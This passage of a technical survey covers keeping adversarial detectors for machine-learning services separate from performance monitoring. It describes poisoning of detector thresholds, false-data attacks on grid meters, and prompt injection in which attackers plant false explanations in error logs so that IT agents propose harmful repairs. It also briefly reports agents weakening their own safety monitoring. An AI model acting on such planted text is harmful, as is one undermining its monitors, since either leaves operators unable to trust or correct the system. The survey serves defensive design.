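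Defeating this method takes somewhat more poison because there are more places to fill. Ten planted prompts leave five of the 15 places for other prompts, while 20 fill them all. The detectors still flagged 15.3% to 48.9% of harmful prompts when 1% of the traffic sample was poisoned, but only 0.9% to 1.8% when 2% was.

A large enough wave of ordinary attacks could weaken a detector that recalibrates during the wave, even if the attacker plants nothing carefully. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the sample, there were 50 of them, but only about 15 prompts could score above the threshold. This pushed the threshold up, and the detection rate fell to between 20.5% and 32%.

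Another repair, rescaling the probe's inputs to match the averages and spread of live traffic, failed even without an attacker. The false-positive rate was about 5 to 24 times its target because live traffic is mostly harmless, while half of the probe's training prompts were harmful.

These attacks require very different access. To poison 2% of live traffic at the hypothetical service, an attacker would have to send about 20,000 requests a day, but could do so from ordinary accounts. Poisoning the stored set takes only ten entries, but the attacker must be able to write to it or supply some of its contents. Both attacks also require the attacker to be able to tell which prompts score highest. Shire and Kim assume this access and don't show that any real attacker has it. Their results favour a stored set if operators can use access controls to restrict who changes it.

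An attacker could also produce the model update itself. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a model to give lower scores to prompts from one category of harm. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five attempts, but the drop didn't show up in overall AUROC or the estimated false-positive rate. Resetting the threshold on clean prompts didn't restore detection.

A hidden set of *canaries*, labelled harmful prompts kept only for testing (47 to 99 per category), did reveal the attack. The canaries caught all eight of the stronger attacks that had lowered detection this much. But the researchers created this test after seeing the attacks, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. Canaries also protect only the categories they cover, and only while they stay secret.

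### An update gate, step by step

A trusted reference set can keep a threshold accurate, but a detector still needs new examples to learn new attacks. An update gate controls how those examples enter the training data. The steps below have different kinds of support, and none of the studies discussed here tested the full sequence.

| Step | What the operators do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record origin | Store who sent each example, when it arrived and who labelled it | Some tested defences need this information |
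| 2. Cap each source | Limit one source's share of the training data | Mathematical results for simple models |
| 3. Quarantine | Wait before using new data | Engineering judgement |
| 4. Screen | Remove suspicious examples | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 5. Train a candidate | Fit a new detector and leave the current one running | Proofs and experiments on related designs |
| 6. Test | Measure errors on protected labelled examples | Experiments |
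| 7. Run silently | Score live traffic without acting on the scores | Engineering judgement |
| 8. Release | Put the candidate into use | Engineering judgement |
| 9. Keep a rollback | Keep an earlier detector ready | Small experiments |

**Origin, caps and quarantine.** The cap follows from the moving-centre result, in which the attacker's share of the data limits how far they can shift a detector. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) also supports the cap. It calculates *certified bounds*, which are proven limits on the damage that any attacker can do under stated assumptions, for an attacker who watches the model learn and adapts each poisoned example to its current state.

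In the simplest case, which resembles the moving centre, a model estimates an average and an attacker supplies 5% of the points. If each of the attacker's points must lie within a distance *R* of the true average, the long-run average of the estimate can be wrong by at most 0.05*R*, even if the attacker adapts to the model's current state.

Bose and colleagues also derived bounds for linear classifiers and tested them on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. Every attack they tried did less damage than the bound allowed. They leave deep networks, which include most modern detectors, to future work.

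A cap works only if operators can tell sources apart, and Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker may pose as many users. A cap on the total share can also miss a narrowly targeted attack, like those in the antivirus experiments. Limiting the number of near-identical examples might help with that, but operators would have to use their judgement to set the limit.

Quarantine gives slow checks time to finish and lets operators see whether a suspicious batch was part of a longer campaign. Wang and Feizi suggest that delaying an attack's success would give detection methods more data, but they don't test a waiting period. A long quarantine keeps the detector out of date.

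**Screening.** Wang and colleagues tested three filters against an attacker who fully knew their rules. The strongest was the Slab filter, which draws a line between the centres of the two classes and rejects examples that lie too far from their own class's centre along that line. In several tests, it blocked the attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. The weakest filter limited only the overall size of an input. The filters learned what was normal from clean data that the attacker couldn't tamper with, which is another use for a trusted reference set.

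With 10% of the stream poisoned, errors were usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the examples, because stricter settings removed too much useful data. Slab filtering did little against the mislabelled antivirus files described earlier.

Dolejš and colleagues screened files with three models that examined different features, and admitted a file only if all three agreed. This stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files, but admitted only 84.5% of clean files. The model that examined file structure stopped 94.2% of the heavily altered files by itself, so the other two added little. Those files were also less damaging than files with only two extra import entries. The experiment covered a single round of poisoning.

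**Training a candidate.** Engineers can limit the effect of a short attack by training several models on data from different periods and letting them vote. Suppose a detector combines votes from 24 models, each trained on a different month of data. An attack that lasts six months can corrupt at most six of them. A 19 to 5 verdict would stand even if all six votes changed, since the result would still be 13 to 11, but a 17 to 7 verdict could be reversed to 11 to 13.

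Wang and Feizi tested this arrangement on the news headlines. For a sizeable share of them, they could guarantee that no attack lasting up to about six to nine months would change the answer, however much data the attacker added. Accuracy fell only slightly. The guarantee holds only if attackers can't forge an example's arrival date, and it doesn't cover an attack that continues through most of the two years.

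Some detectors also store old examples and replay them at each update to avoid forgetting earlier attacks. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted stored example can affect every later update. The gate should therefore check these stored examples as well as new data.

**Testing.** The protected examples should include harmless inputs, to measure false alarms, and known attacks from each important category, to measure missed attacks. Operators should measure both at the threshold they plan to use. The canary results support testing each category separately, since a drop in one can be hidden in the total. Examples that have just passed through the gate shouldn't enter this test set automatically, or an attacker could gradually influence both the detector and the test set.

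**Silent running and release.** A silent run would quickly reveal a failure as large as the one in Mistral-7B, because the detector would flag about 76 of 500 harmless requests instead of five. The run would reveal much less about an attack on one rare category. These studies don't settle how long to run the candidate silently or whether to release it to all traffic at once.

**Rollback.** The evidence for keeping a fallback comes mainly from a test on handwritten digits. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, combined a classifier that learned quickly with one that learned 1,000 times more slowly. They used 200 clean examples to set each one's weight. The fast classifier had 92% of the weight before the attack. Its share gradually fell to 8% when 17% of the incoming data was poisoned, which reduced the damage, and rose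 again once the fast classifier recovered.

Complete rollback is more complicated for a detector that reads the protected model's internal states. If operators restore last month's probe and threshold but keep this month's language model, they recreate the mismatch that Shire and Kim measured. Operators need to store each detector with the version of the protected model it was calibrated on, and either restore both or recalibrate the old detector for the new model.

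## How much does an independent telemetry stream help?

An update gate relies on telemetry that records who sent each example and when it arrived, and people outside the system write part of that telemetry. A second telemetry stream can expose tampering with the first, but only if the attacker can't falsify both streams so that they agree.

Telemetry takes three forms. Logs are text records of single events, metrics are numbers measured over time (such as errors per minute), and traces follow one request through the services that handle it. Error logs are the easiest for outsiders to write to, because a useful error record includes the input that caused the error. When a login fails, the log often stores the username someone typed, and when a page doesn't exist, it stores the address someone requested.

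Cloud providers record file names and the text a program sends to identify itself exactly as received, as Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) point out in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*. They are right to do so, since this text is evidence, but every program that later reads the log also reads the attacker's words. The paper's prototype, which investigates break-ins, groups events using only fields that the provider fills in, but it still passes text written by outsiders to a language model without the protections the paper recommends.

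The content of the text in a log can affect a language model that reads the log to decide what to do next, but not a program that only counts errors.

### Agents that believe the logs

Some companies now run IT operations with language model agents, which can call tools and work through several steps. After an alarm, the agent reads telemetry, looks for the cause, and proposes or carries out a repair. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an outsider plants a false explanation in that telemetry.

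The attacker had no password and knew nothing about the agent. The attacker sent requests that failed, which put text of the attacker's choosing into the error records. In that text, the attacker gave a plausible cause for the errors and suggested a harmful repair, such as reverting to an old version of a program with known security flaws.

The researchers tested every combination of three demonstration applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. Another language model judged whether each proposed repair matched the attacker's, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 runs they checked by hand.

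The failed requests also pushed web errors above 100 within a minute, the threshold for the alarm that started the agent. The performance monitor correctly detected the rise in errors, but its alarm led the agent to the planted text.

Ordinary prompt injections, such as orders to ignore all previous instructions, never worked in a comparison test. The false explanation probably worked because it looked like help with the agent's own task. It also got past prompt injection filters. Two, from Microsoft and Meta, flagged none of the planted texts, and a third flagged 15%.

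Both models are now out of date, and the newer GPT-4.1 was somewhat harder to fool than GPT-4o (84% compared with 96%). *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April 2026 by planting commands in cloud logs. Agents tried to run the planted command in 0% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to 86.2% with Llama 3.3 70B. Telling agents to investigate without repairing anything reduced the rate to 30% for Llama and below 2% for every other model.

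An agent that resists planted commands may still be fooled by false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on agents using GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with planted instructions and 49.1% with planted false data. The agents worked on simulated tasks such as email and banking, so the figures may not apply to IT operations. But the false explanations that Pasquini and colleagues planted resemble false data more than commands. None of these tests covers the strongest current models.

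### Keeping outsiders' text away from the agent

The attack succeeded slightly less often on the demonstration online shop (92%) than on the social network (97%). Pasquini and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the shop having more telemetry that outsiders can't write to, which made the agent less likely to come across a planted entry.

This is weak evidence for adding more telemetry. The gap is about three runs out of 60, which could easily be chance. The extra telemetry also seems to have helped only by diluting the planted text, and the attacker still succeeded more than 90% of the time.

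Their defence, AIOpsShield, removes the planted text instead. Before deploying the agent, engineers send requests to the application with a unique marker word in every field they can find. They then search the telemetry for the marker to find where outsiders can write. A language model produces a template for each kind of affected record, showing which parts come from outside.

Whenever the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Human staff can still access the original records.

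The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 12 for a hotel booking site and 132 for the shop. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded. The agent did almost as well on routine tasks, succeeding in 17 of 36 attempts, compared with 18 without the defence.

Those routine tasks came from only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user. Neither seems to depend on what a customer typed. The defence could do more harm if a strange character in a customer's name caused the crash, because it would hide that character from the agent.

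The evaluation also reused the earlier attacks, so it didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker would look for a field the engineers had missed, or for records too irregular to fit a template. Engineers have an advantage because they can read the application's source code.

Defences that try to recognise or contain malicious text have done less well. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested a security assistant that used GPT-4o mini, a small older model. On average, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one, which marked log fields as untrusted and restricted the assistant's possible answers. The two studies used different attacks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a template has the clear advantage of removing outside text without having to judge whether it is malicious.

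The same removal would severely weaken many adversarial detectors, because a web attack often sits in the address or username that AIOpsShield replaces. This is a good reason to separate the telemetry, so that the agent that repairs faults can work from cleaned records while a detector that cannot change the system reads the originals.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) builds a similar division into its record format, keeping operational facts in fixed structures and storing untrusted text separately. No prompt injection succeeded in 50 trials of each configuration, although a true success rate of up to about 6% could still produce that result. The system also detected all 500 alterations the researchers made to stored records. Such checks can show that a record hasn't changed since it was stored, but they can't detect one that was already false when it was stored.

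### When every reading agrees

Attackers who get further into a system may be able to falsify numbers as well as text. One defence is to compare readings that should match. Electricity grids have long used this kind of check, but *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed how an attacker can defeat it.

A grid's control centre estimates the state of the network from meter readings, using the equation

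z = Hx + e

Here *z* is the list of *m* meter readings, *x* is the list of *n* unknown quantities, and *e* is measurement error. The matrix *H* gives what each meter should read for any value of *x*. The centre finds the estimate *x̂* that best fits the readings, then calculates the *residual*, *z − Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from *x̂*. The centre raises an alarm if the residual is large.

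Suppose an attacker adds errors *a* to the readings, and chooses them so that *a = Hc* for some list of numbers *c*. The false readings now look exactly as they would if the true state had changed by *c*. The best estimate therefore moves from *x̂* to *x̂ + c*, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

This is the same residual as before. If the original readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is.

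For example, three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. There is one unknown, *H* is a column of three ones, and the best estimate is the mean of their readings.

| Meters the attacker changes | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| One | 16, 10, 10 | 12 | 4, −2, −2 |
| Two | 16, 16, 10 | 14 | 2, 2, −4 |
| All three | 16, 16, 16 | 16 | 0, 0, 0 |

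If an attacker raises all three meters to 16, the readings agree. If the attacker raises only two, the readings disagree, but the untouched meter has the largest residual. Liu and colleagues describe a common repair method that removes the reading with the largest residual and recalculates. Here it would remove the correct reading and keep the two false ones, which agree with each other. Operators would need some other reason to trust the third meter, such as knowing that an attacker couldn't have reached it.

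Liu and colleagues prove that in a system with *m* meters and *n* unknowns, an attacker who controls any *k* meters can always find a hidden attack if *k > m − n*. With three meters and one unknown, the attacker must control all three to have this guarantee. In a large grid, an attacker who can choose the meters may need far fewer, because each unknown affects only some of the readings. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 was usually enough to give one unknown a false value of the attacker's choice. The number of meters that depend on a quantity and are outside the attacker's reach is therefore a better guide to safety than the total number of meters.

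The attack is hard to carry out on a real grid. The attacker must know *H*, which changes with maintenance and which power companies normally keep in their control centres. The attacker must also tamper with protected meters or their data, and experienced staff might notice something wrong. The calculations also use a simplified linear model of the grid.

In a machine learning service, the relations between readings are often much easier to guess. At the hypothetical service from the first section, the gateway's count of requests should match the number of entries in the request log. If the gateway counts 1,000,000 requests and an intruder deletes the entries for 1,000 attacks, the log will hold only 999,000. If both figures pass through the same message broker, an intruder who controls the broker can change the gateway count to match. If the gateway's figure travels separately, the gap remains,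 but it is only 0.1%, and staff would probably overlook it if the log normally loses that many entries.

### A cross-check in a working network

Comparing redundant readings can work very well against accidental faults. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied a large cloud company's network, where a central controller decides how to route traffic. Incorrect inputs to the controller caused more than a third of the network's major outages over five years.

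In one case, a software update let a program pass on its map of the network before all the routers had answered, so the map was missing about a third of the available capacity. Existing checks missed the error because they looked only for an empty map or an empty region.

CrossCheck compares the controller's information with measurements from the routers. Bytes leaving one end of a link, for example, should match the bytes arriving at the other end. A few bad router readings cause local mismatches, while a wrong map or traffic estimate causes mismatches all along the affected routes. CrossCheck uses this difference to avoid false alarms.

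The system ran silently on the live network for four weeks. It raised no false alarms in normal operation and caught the only incorrect input known to have occurred, though one incident is too few to estimate a detection rate. In simulations, it detected every case in which traffic estimates were off by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms even with 30% of router signals missing or corrupted.

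These tests covered faults and bugs, which rarely produce errors that are consistent with each other. An attacker would choose changes that are consistent, which in the grid simulations usually meant altering fewer than 1% of the meters. A system like CrossCheck could still make an attack harder, because the attacker would have to falsify readings at both ends of a link and often along a whole route.

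### How much overlap ruins the benefit?

Most pairs of telemetry streams are partly independent, so their combined miss rate falls between the two extremes given earlier for paired detectors. Let *p* be the share of attacks that each stream misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first part is the result for independent streams, and the second is the extra overlap. In the table, each stream misses 10% of attacks.

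| Correlation between misses | Share of attacks both streams miss | Missed out of 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 almost doubles the number of attacks that get past both streams. At 0.5, the second stream catches only 45 of the 100 attacks that the first one missed, although it catches 90% of attacks overall.

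One shared weakness can cause a correlation of about this size. Suppose a faulty collector hides 50 of 1,000 attacks from both streams, and each stream independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950. Each stream misses 100 attacks, and about 53 escape both. If engineers halve the number that each stream misses on its own, about 51 still escape both. If they fix the collector instead, about three escape both.

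Engineers can estimate the correlation by running test attacks and measuring how often the second stream misses an attack that the first one missed. The estimate holds only for attacks like the ones they tested. An attacker who learns about the shared collector will target it, and the correlation for those attacks could be close to 1.

### What makes two streams independent

Two streams can share parts at every stage between an event and its stored record. The table lists six places to check for shared parts. It draws on the studies above and on ordinary engineering judgement, and none of the studies measures how much each place matters.

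| Shared part | How it can affect both streams | A more independent arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Collection point | An event that one program fails to record is missing from both | Record requests at the gateway and again at the model |
| Software | One bug or security flaw corrupts both | Use different programs to collect and process each stream |
| Credentials | One stolen password gives access to both | Use separate accounts |
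| Transport | Someone floods or alters the one broker | Send each stream by its own route |
| Clock | Wrong times put events outside the period that staff search | Use separate time sources and compare them |
| Storage | One intruder deletes or rewrites both | Store each stream separately, with at least one in append-only storage |

CrossCheck has several of these features. It takes readings from both ends of each link, sends them to dedicated databases, and keeps its checking program separate from the software that controls the network. Krentsel and colleagues also kept the checking program simple to make bugs less likely.

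Errors in an independent telemetry stream can still share a cause, because many of its readings depend on router software. In one incident, a bug in a router operating system duplicated some messages, and one copy in each pair wrongly reported that no packets had arrived. Two routers at opposite ends of a link could both send bad readings if they ran the same faulty version.

Records of an agent's actions need similar protection against tampering. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends that ordinary code outside the language model write these records to a store that the agent can't change. Each record includes a timestamp and a hash of the previous record, which is a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. If someone later alters a record, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next one.

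This arrangement can still fail if an agent acts through a route that nobody logs or an attacker floods the system with events. It also assumes that the recording code is sound and that no operator with access to the store rewrites the records.

Two streams that share nothing on the list can still fail for the same reason. Both record the same requests, so an attacker who behaves exactly like an ordinary customer leaves ordinary records in both. The same engineers usually decide what each stream should contain, and they may overlook the same kind of attack in both. One administrator may also have authority over both sets of accounts.

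Independent streams must also record some of the same events if investigators are to check one against the other. A network log and a log from an individual computer may cover different parts of the same break-in. Together they give investigators a fuller picture, but if only one log records an event, investigators can't use the other to detect that someone has altered that record.

In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built realistic logs for 56 break-ins based on published reports and asked language model agents to investigate. With all the logs available, 70.1% of the attackers' provable actions required at least two records as evidence. For example, one record might show that process 412 created a file, while another shows which program that process was running. For 63.4% of the actions, more than one set of records would have been enough, which gives investigators some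 protection if a record disappears.

When the agents had only the logs from individual computers, the share of provable actions that they backed with enough evidence fell by 1.6 percentage points. Their reports no longer included enough evidence for 35.5% of the actions they had supported before, even though the remaining logs still contained it, but better results on other actions offset most of this loss. Some of the change may be ordinary variation between separate runs. The comparison also left out actions that became impossible to prove without the network logs, so the 1.6-point drop understates what those logs contribute.

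### Comparing metrics, traces and logs

Many services already collect metrics, traces and logs, which could check each other. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose converting all three into comparable features and measuring how far apart they are. The telemetry counts as consistent if

d(metrics, traces, logs) ≤ δ

where *d* is a measure of disagreement and *δ* is the largest disagreement that the operators will accept. They set *δ* using clean data before testing any attacks.

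For example, the metrics might count 500 failed requests in ten minutes, while the logs contain 500 matching errors and the traces show 480. The largest gap between these counts, as a share of the highest count, is *d* = 4%, which is within a 5% limit. If an intruder deletes 200 of the log entries, *d* rises to 40% and the check fails.

A failed check doesn't show which source is wrong. Bilal and colleagues suggest that the system then look for more evidence or give its agent less freedom to act alone. They haven't tested the check, so its error rates are unknown. The limit would also be hard to set for a service that keeps traces for only a small sample of its requests, because chance alone would cause larger gaps.

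Bilal and colleagues warn that correlated sensors can agree and still be wrong. This could easily happen with metrics, traces and logs. Some systems calculate their metrics from the logs, so deleting a log entry lowers both the log count and the metric, and the two still match. All three may also pass through the same collector, where an intruder could change them together.

The attack on IT agents exposes a different weakness. The attacker sent requests that really failed, so metrics, traces and logs could all record them accurately and pass the check. Only the explanation planted in the error text was false. To catch this, the agent would have to test it against something outsiders can't write to, such as the server's actual configuration. Bilal and colleagues recommend this approach for tickets, repair guides and other workflow documents, which they would let an agent use as leads but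 not as sufficient grounds for a change.

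## How are the two pipelines kept apart in a running system?

Operators of the hypothetical service from the first section could separate its adversarial detector from its performance monitor in six steps. Each step stops a particular kind of attack but not others. The design combines published security controls with engineering judgement, and some of its parts are better supported by evidence than the whole.

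### From the gateway to the dashboard

The first step is to copy each request at the gateway, before the application handles it, and each prediction on its way back. The detector reads these copies instead of the application's log, so an intruder who takes over the application can't hide an attack by rewriting that log. However, the copies still contain whatever the attacker wrote, and they miss anything that reaches the model by another route, such as a poisoned document that a language model fetches while answering.

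Some attackers may flood the copying link to keep requests from being recorded, rather than alter the records. The hypothetical service normally receives about 12 requests a second. If the link can carry 100 a second and an attacker raises the total to 1,000, the gateway has to drop about 90% of the copies, and a real attack sent during the flood has the same chance of leaving no record. If the gateway numbers every request before copying it, staff can at least tell from the missing numbers that records are gone.

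The gateway should also record the account and arrival time itself instead of trusting anything in the request. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test on agent logs in which one planted line of text fooled a simple check of the content's source in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged.

The second step is to send the copies one way to a separate store. SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls (NIST, 2020), describes hardware for this, often called a data diode, which lets data into a protected network but not out. Someone who breaks into the application can't use that link to read the detector's files. The hardware doesn't block malicious requests, though, and because it carries no replies, the store can't request a lost copy again.

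The store should be append-only, so that programs can add records but can't change or delete them. This stops an intruder from erasing evidence of an attack. NIST lists further protections, including write-once discs, keeping the records on a different operating system from the one being recorded, and requiring two people to approve any deletion. But operators who discover poisoned examples in an append-only store can't delete them either, so the retraining job needs a separate list of records to ignore.

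The third step is to compute the detector's features from this store, so an attacker who corrupts the shared feature store, perhaps by changing a customer's recorded history, doesn't affect the detector's inputs. But some useful facts, such as the age of an account, aren't in the request, and if the detector gets them from the shared feature store, it also gets any corruption there. A detector that reads the protected model's internal states would have to run its own copy of the model, because the gateway never sees those states.

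Feature code is a risk because it processes hostile input inside the protected network. NIST recommends converting incoming data to a standard internal format and keeping as little unrelated code as possible inside a security boundary, since a bug in any code there could affect security. Conversion can remove the odd spelling or encoding that reveals an attack, so the store should also keep the original data.

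The fourth step is to run the detector under its own accounts and encryption keys. An attacker who steals a password from the performance team then can't raise the detector's threshold. In draft advice on AI systems, NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, prediction services and monitoring agents separate identities, each restricted to specific data, model files and computing resources. For the hypothetical service, the permissions might look like this:

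| Account | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway copier | Live requests and predictions | Can only add records to the store |
| Detector | The store, its own model and threshold | Can only add alarms to a queue |
| Detector's retraining job | Examples that have passed the update gate | Candidate detectors |
| Two detector managers, acting together | Alarms and test results | The threshold and the detector in use |
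| Performance monitor | Application telemetry and released alarms | Its own dashboard |
| AI agents that repair faults | Cleaned telemetry | Approved application settings |

Separate accounts don't stop an administrator who can grant permissions on both sides, or someone who steals that administrator's password. Changing the threshold therefore requires two people, as shown in the table. NIST recommends the same arrangement for deleting audit records, and suggests rotating those people to make collusion harder. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened their own safety monitoring, which is a good reason not to let any AI agent change the detector, its threshold or its records.

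The fifth step is to give the detector no public interface, so outsiders can't submit inputs and read the scores. Even a yes-or-no answer would help them. Suppose an attacker can blend a harmless input with an attack in any proportion, and the detector flags every blend that contains more than a certain share of the attack. The attacker tests the halfway blend, sees whether it is flagged, and halves the remaining range with each further test. Ten tests locate that share to within about 0.1% of the full range.

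Visible refusals would give the attacker the same feedback. For similar reasons, NIST lists a control that stops a system from telling senders that their badly formatted input failed a check. In the design described here, the detector works on copies and can't refuse a request. A service that has to stop attacks immediately also needs a filter in front of the model, and attackers can test that filter.

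The last step is to release only selected alarms to the operations dashboard. The link into the store is one-way, so the alarms need a second link going out. This link should accept only a fixed format, such as a time, a category code and a record number. An attacker then can't use an alarm to pass text to the dashboard or to an IT agent that reads it. An intruder who can see the dashboard also learns less about how the detector works.

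That intruder can learn from even a short alarm that the detector has detected something. Attackers can also trigger alarms deliberately to hide a real one. A detector that someone has switched off sends no alarms, which looks the same as a day without attacks, so the outgoing link should also carry a regular signal, such as the result of a scheduled test attack.

### A patent application for a hidden detector

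Harman, which makes car electronics and audio equipment, has applied for a patent on a detector with no direct external interface. *Defending Machine Learning Systems from Adversarial Attacks* (Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) describes a module inside a machine learning system. The module receives each input and the protected model's prediction, and scores how well the two fit. If the score reaches a predefined threshold, the system can warn a user or consult another source of information.

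One version of the module uses a surrogate, a second model that can be simpler than the protected model and trained on less data. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign and the protected model classifies it as a speed limit sign. The surrogate extracts features from the same picture, and the module compares them with the features expected of speed limit signs. If the surrogate's features still resemble a stop sign's, the module gives the picture a high score. The attack succeeds if the stickers also make those features resemble a speed limit sign's.

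The other version adds a fixed set of small random changes to the input. A specially trained model responds to each changed input, and the module measures how far these responses are from the ones expected for the predicted class.

Engineers can update the module without changing the protected model or seeing its code, which provides update separation. The surrogate also provides some model separation, although the module still relies on the protected model's prediction to choose which features to expect. There is less infrastructure separation, because the application claims a system in which one memory stores both the protected model and the module. An intruder who controls that computer could reach both.

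A patent application describes an invention to which the applicant wants exclusive rights, and isn't evidence that the invention is effective. Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai and colleagues argue that the module will be difficult to compromise because attackers can't access it from outside. This is plausible for an attacker who can only send inputs, but attackers can sometimes build a useful substitute for a model they can't query, as the malware experiments described earlier showed.

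### Three layouts

Operators don't have to adopt all six steps, and they can choose how much the two pipelines share. In a *shared pipeline*, the detector and the performance monitor use the same log, feature store, retraining job, accounts and dashboard. With *shared raw data*, both start from the same gateway copies, but the detector has its own features, learning data, permissions and alarms. With *full duplication*, each pipeline has its own collectors, storage, machines and staff.

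| Kind of separation | Shared pipeline | Shared raw data | Full duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | No | No, although append-only storage protects the shared records | Yes, but both streams record the same requests |
| Model | Only if the detector has its own features | Yes | Yes, if the two sides use different features |
| Update | No | Yes | Only if the two sides learn from different sources |
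| Infrastructure | No | Partly, because the gateway is shared | Yes, if no administrator controls both sides |
| Output | No | Yes | Yes |

The six-step design uses shared raw data if the performance monitor also works from the gateway copies. If the monitor keeps using the application's own log, the design is closer to full duplication, and investigators can compare the log with the copies.

The best layout depends on the attacker. Suppose customers can report wrong verdicts, and an attacker submits false reports from ordinary accounts. In a shared pipeline, those reports can enter the retraining data for both models. With shared raw data, they don't affect the detector if it learns only from examples that have passed an update gate. Full duplication may give no protection, because the models in both pipelines can learn the same mistakes if they receive the same false reports.

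If the pipelines share raw data, an intruder who has taken over the gateway can leave an attack out of the copies that feed both. Full duplication does better if its second collector is somewhere else, such as next to the model, because that collector still records the attack.

Full duplication therefore differs from shared raw data in the kind of attack it addresses, as well as in strength. Most of the poisoning attacks in earlier sections need only an ordinary account or a way to submit examples, and separate learning protects against these more than a second set of machines does. The second set becomes more important once an attacker has broken into the system.

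### What official texts require

The strongest official requirements for this kind of separation come from general computer security. US federal agencies must by law protect their information systems with controls from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020). The current release, 5.2.0 (August 2025), didn't change the wording of any of the controls discussed here.

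Other organisations may have to follow the catalogue because of a contract or their own rules. Tarleton State University's *AU-9*, for example, makes the people who run its computer systems responsible for protecting audit logs.

An agency starts with a *baseline* and then adapts it. A baseline is a standard set of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Online guides such as CSF Tools' *SC-3*, grokify's *SC* and Open Security Architecture show which baselines include a given control.

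| Control | What it requires | Lowest baseline that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| AU-9 | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion, and alert staff if any of these happen | Low |
| AU-9(2) | Store audit records on a physically different system | High |
| SC-3 | Isolate security functions from other functions | High |
| SC-7(21) | Isolate the components that support chosen missions or business functions | High |
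| AU-9(1) | Write audit trails to write-once media | None |
| SC-7(13) | Put security tools on physically separate subnetworks | None |
| AC-4(7) | Enforce one-way data flows with hardware | None |

An organisation can choose to adopt a control outside the baselines, or a contract can require it. Several steps in the design above are therefore optional even for federal agencies.

SC-3 comes closest to requiring separation between the two pipelines. NIST gives auditing, intrusion detection and protection from malicious code as examples of security functions. An adversarial detector would reasonably count as a security function too, while a performance monitor usually wouldn't. On this reading, an agency that uses the high baseline must isolate the detector from the monitor, unless it has a reason to adapt the requirement.

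But SC-3 mentions neither machine learning nor performance monitoring. It covers infrastructure separation much better than update separation, because it concerns where code runs and who can reach it. An agency could isolate a detector perfectly and still retrain it on feedback from attackers.

FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use, requires high-impact systems to copy their audit records to a separate physical system or component "at least weekly" under control AU-9(2), according to Cloudaware's *AU-9(2) Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components (H)*. A provider that copied its records only once a week could give an intruder up to seven days to alter them before the next copy. A gateway that copies each request immediately reduces this to seconds.

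AU-12(1), in the same catalogue, calls for organisations to compile audit records from different components into one system-wide trail, ordered by time. The two stores can still stay separate, because NIST allows the combined trail to be "logical or physical". Investigators could search both through one read-only view while each store keeps its own accounts and keys.

NIST's more specific text on AI is still draft advice. Its January 2026 outline selects and adapts SP 800-53 controls for predictive AI and links them to attacks in AI 100-2, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it uses as a list of threats to consider. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project was renamed in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The January outline was still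 the latest control text listed there.

The outline covers two examples of models that learn from their own results. One predicts when equipment will fail and learns from the maintenance the equipment later needs. The other screens job applicants and learns from later interviews and hires. Outsiders can influence the second more easily because applicants write the CVs it processes.

The outline recommends separate identities and also treats activity outside performance thresholds as a possible sign of attack that should lead to a notification and an incident response. This is a good argument against cutting the detector off from the performance monitor completely. A one-way link could carry performance measurements to the detector without letting the monitor's accounts change it. Because an attacker may have influenced those measurements, the detector's operators should use them as evidence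 but not let them reset the detector's threshold automatically.

The outline assumes that an organisation already uses the moderate baseline, which includes AU-9 but not SC-3 or separate storage under AU-9(2). NIST's list of further controls for possible inclusion, which NIST describes as incomplete, includes system partitioning and process isolation but not SC-3 or AU-9(2). Neither the catalogue nor the outline explicitly requires adversarial detection to be separated from performance monitoring.

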